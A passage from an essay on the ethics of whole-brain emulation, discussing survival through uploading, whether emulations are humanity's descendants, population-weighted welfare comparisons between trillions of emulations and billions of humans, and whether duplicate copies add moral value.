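| Mostly or fully expect not | 4 (18%) |

Overall, 73 per cent at least leaned towards yes and 23 per cent towards no. McKenzie and colleagues recruited this small sample through a conference and professional networks, in a field that attracts optimists. Respondents with no interest in biostasis for themselves could answer as they imagined an acquaintance would. Philosophers are less hopeful. In a recent survey the team cites, 40 per cent said a teletransporter like Walker's would kill its user and 35 per cent said the user would survive.

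One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would also be enthusiastic about it, so its satisfaction would not be evidence of whether the original had survived. If the first volunteers all believed in uploading, the world could fill with emulations who were sure they had survived, whether or not they had.

Whether an emulation is the same person as the human who was scanned matters enormously to anyone about to be scanned, but even a positive answer would do little to reassure humanity as a whole. In Hanson's scenario, most emulations are copies of a few hundred people. Even if those people survive many times over, eight billion others will not have become emulations.

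### Children or replacements

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought of intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which Blackford and Broderick discuss, he expected these "artificial progeny" to take over culture and intelligence while biological humans played a rapidly shrinking part. Parents don't usually see their children inheriting the world as a tragedy. Hanson also thinks of emulations as descendants, and he has argued in later writing about AI that ordinary descendants would drift away from our values too, given enough time. On this view, anyone who objects that emulations would be strange should compare them with the humans of a thousand years from now, who might be just as strange.

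The comparison with children is weaker in two respects. Children usually inherit after their parents have had their turn, while emulations could push living people aside within a few years. Most people would also have no descendants among the emulations, so they would be giving way to other people's.

A separate question is whether it is fair to prefer biological humans at all. Walker calls the belief that one material is inherently superior to another "substratism", and compares it to racism. But the philosopher Bernard Williams, though not writing about emulations, argued that loyalty to fellow humans differs from racial prejudice and needs no proof that humans are superior by some neutral standard. An emulation like Ann, who remembers a human childhood and has a living brother, might still count as a fellow human, in which case that loyalty could include her.

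The political philosopher G. A. Cohen offers a reason for caution that doesn't rank humans above anyone. In "Rescuing Conservatism", he argued that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. Someone who would happily exchange an old friend for a slightly kinder and funnier one hasn't understood friendship. Cohen wasn't writing about emulation, but his argument applies naturally to human civilisation. Replacing it with a slightly better one would be a loss, and the improvement might not make up for that loss.

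Cohen's argument is stronger against destroying existing things than against adding others beside them. Icelandic has fewer than half a million speakers and hardly any influence on world affairs, but a flourishing literature. Human families, languages and religions might do equally well in a world that mostly ignored them. Some valuable activities would suffer more. A human physicist could hardly hope to discover anything first, and human voters would no longer decide what happened to the planet. People who value those activities have reason to mind being marginal even if they remain rich and safe.

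Cohen's reasoning favours keeping what we already have. Once emulations exist, they are people with their own friendships and traditions, so the same reasoning also favours keeping them. Anyone who wants to rely on it to keep humans central would have to act before emulations are made.

### Trillions against billions

With eight billion humans and a trillion emulations, there are 125 emulations for every human. If each counts equally as a person, the emulations' interests outweigh the humans' in almost any sum. Even someone who sees a 1 per cent chance that emulations are conscious would have to count them, on average, as ten billion people, which is still more than the eight billion humans.

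Emulations could have more total welfare than humans even if their lives weren't especially good. Suppose a human life is worth 100 units and an emulation's only 1. A trillion emulations would then have 1,000 billion units in total, while eight billion humans would have 800 billion. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion, because it ranks an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller one whose members flourish. Kent (2019) notes in *Replication Ethics* that it troubled Parfit too, and that people who add up welfare in ordinary cases struggle to say where they would stop doing so.

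In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe possible "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that could get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources because they are cheaper to run, think faster or feel greater pleasure. If resources should go wherever they do the most good, such minds would have a claim to nearly all of them. The philosopher Robert Nozick had used a similar creature, the utility monster, as an objection to utilitarianism, but Shulman and Bostrom treat it as something engineers might build.

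"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" compares giving all resources to humans, giving them all to digital minds, and giving digital minds 99.99 per cent and humans the rest. It suggests the last option, which is almost as good for the digital minds as getting everything and could also be very good for humans, because the total would be so much larger. If an emulation economy grew to a million times the size of today's, 0.01 per cent of it would still be a hundred times what the whole world now produces. The large number of emulations is therefore a strong reason to let them have most of the resources, but hardly any reason to take the last small share from humans. Humans would still need some guarantee that they could keep their share.

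Some people think morality requires us to benefit those who exist, but not to create more people. Before any emulations exist, they can deny that the number of possible emulations is a reason to create them, because on their view a trillion people who never come into being have missed nothing. This reply no longer works once a trillion emulations exist, because the emulations are then among those we should benefit.

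Sandberg has proposed a cautious rule: assume that an emulation has whatever mental properties the original brain had. Researchers who emulate a mouse, for example, should treat it as though it could feel pain, and give it a simulated painkiller where they would give a real mouse a real one. The rule is sensible when treating an emulation well takes little effort and cruelty would be terrible. It is a poor guide to whether emulations should take over from humans, because a mistake there would be far worse. Researchers who care for an emulated mouse that feels nothing have wasted a little effort, but if humanity gave way to a trillion emulations that felt nothing, the civilization that followed would have no conscious members. It is consistent to treat every emulation well and still want much better evidence of consciousness before letting them displace people.

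### Whether another copy adds anything

In the sums so far, every copy counts as a new person. Kent asks whether it should. In his thought experiment, Alice is 21 and terminally ill, and doctors can scan her brain just before she dies. They could then emulate the rest of her life once, emulate exactly the same life many times on separate computers, or scan many dying people and emulate each life once. Every life would be equally good, no emulation would know about the others, and none would affect the outside world.

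If each life has a value V, then N lives are worth N × V, whoever lives them. Since one scan costs less than many, the doctors should then scan only Alice and run her N times. Kent finds this hard to accept. He considers a strong view, "replication futility", that repeating Alice's life adds no value, and a weaker one, "replication inferiority", that it adds less than a different person's life would.

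Functionalism gives the strong view some support. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, it may not matter how many machines do the processing. Someone could split every wire in a computer lengthwise and describe the result as two computers running the same program, but it would be odd if that doubled the amount of experience. The weaker view could also rest on fairness, since it seems unjust to give Alice a thousand lives and other people none, but this is an objection to how the lives are distributed and doesn't show that Alice's extra lives are worth less.

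In a 2006 paper, Bostrom defended the opposite view, that a duplicate brain adds a further experience. If the universe is large enough, every possible human experience already occurs somewhere. If duplicates added nothing, nobody in such a universe could add or prevent an experience, and a torturer could say that an exact copy of his victim's pain existed anyway. Few people would accept that excuse, and anyone who thinks a second copy's pain counts in full will find it difficult to explain why its happiness would not count at all.

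An emulation economy would have many near-copies but few exact copies, because two emulations who lived through exactly the same day would do the same work twice. Kent argues that if identical lives add little value, nearly identical lives must add little too, since changing the shade of one pixel in someone's vision can't suddenly create the value of a whole new person.

This could reverse the comparison with humans. Suppose the trillion emulations come from 1,000 people, with a billion copies of each. If every copy counts fully, the emulations outnumber humans 125 to 1. If extra copies add nothing, the emulations count as only 1,000 people. As a compromise, the value of a clan (all the copies of one person) might grow with the square root of its size. Each clan would then count as about 32,000 people and all 1,000 clans as about 32 million, so humans would outweigh the emulations by roughly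 250 to 1.

Kent recognizes that discounting lives for being similar is dangerous, because the same reasoning might apply to cows or ants, or to people whose lives seem much alike from outside. He says it may be wise to treat all existing humans as different enough that the discount never applies. Emulations who already exist would have a good case for the same treatment, since even someone who saw little point in creating another Ann would have no excuse for hurting her once she existed.

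Ann's clan would also become more varied over time. Two copies who separated when she was 40 and then worked in different trades for a subjective century would share less than a third of their memories. They might be less alike than many pairs of sisters. Anyone who discounts copies has to decide how different two Anns must be before they count as two people. Kent raises this problem but does not solve it.
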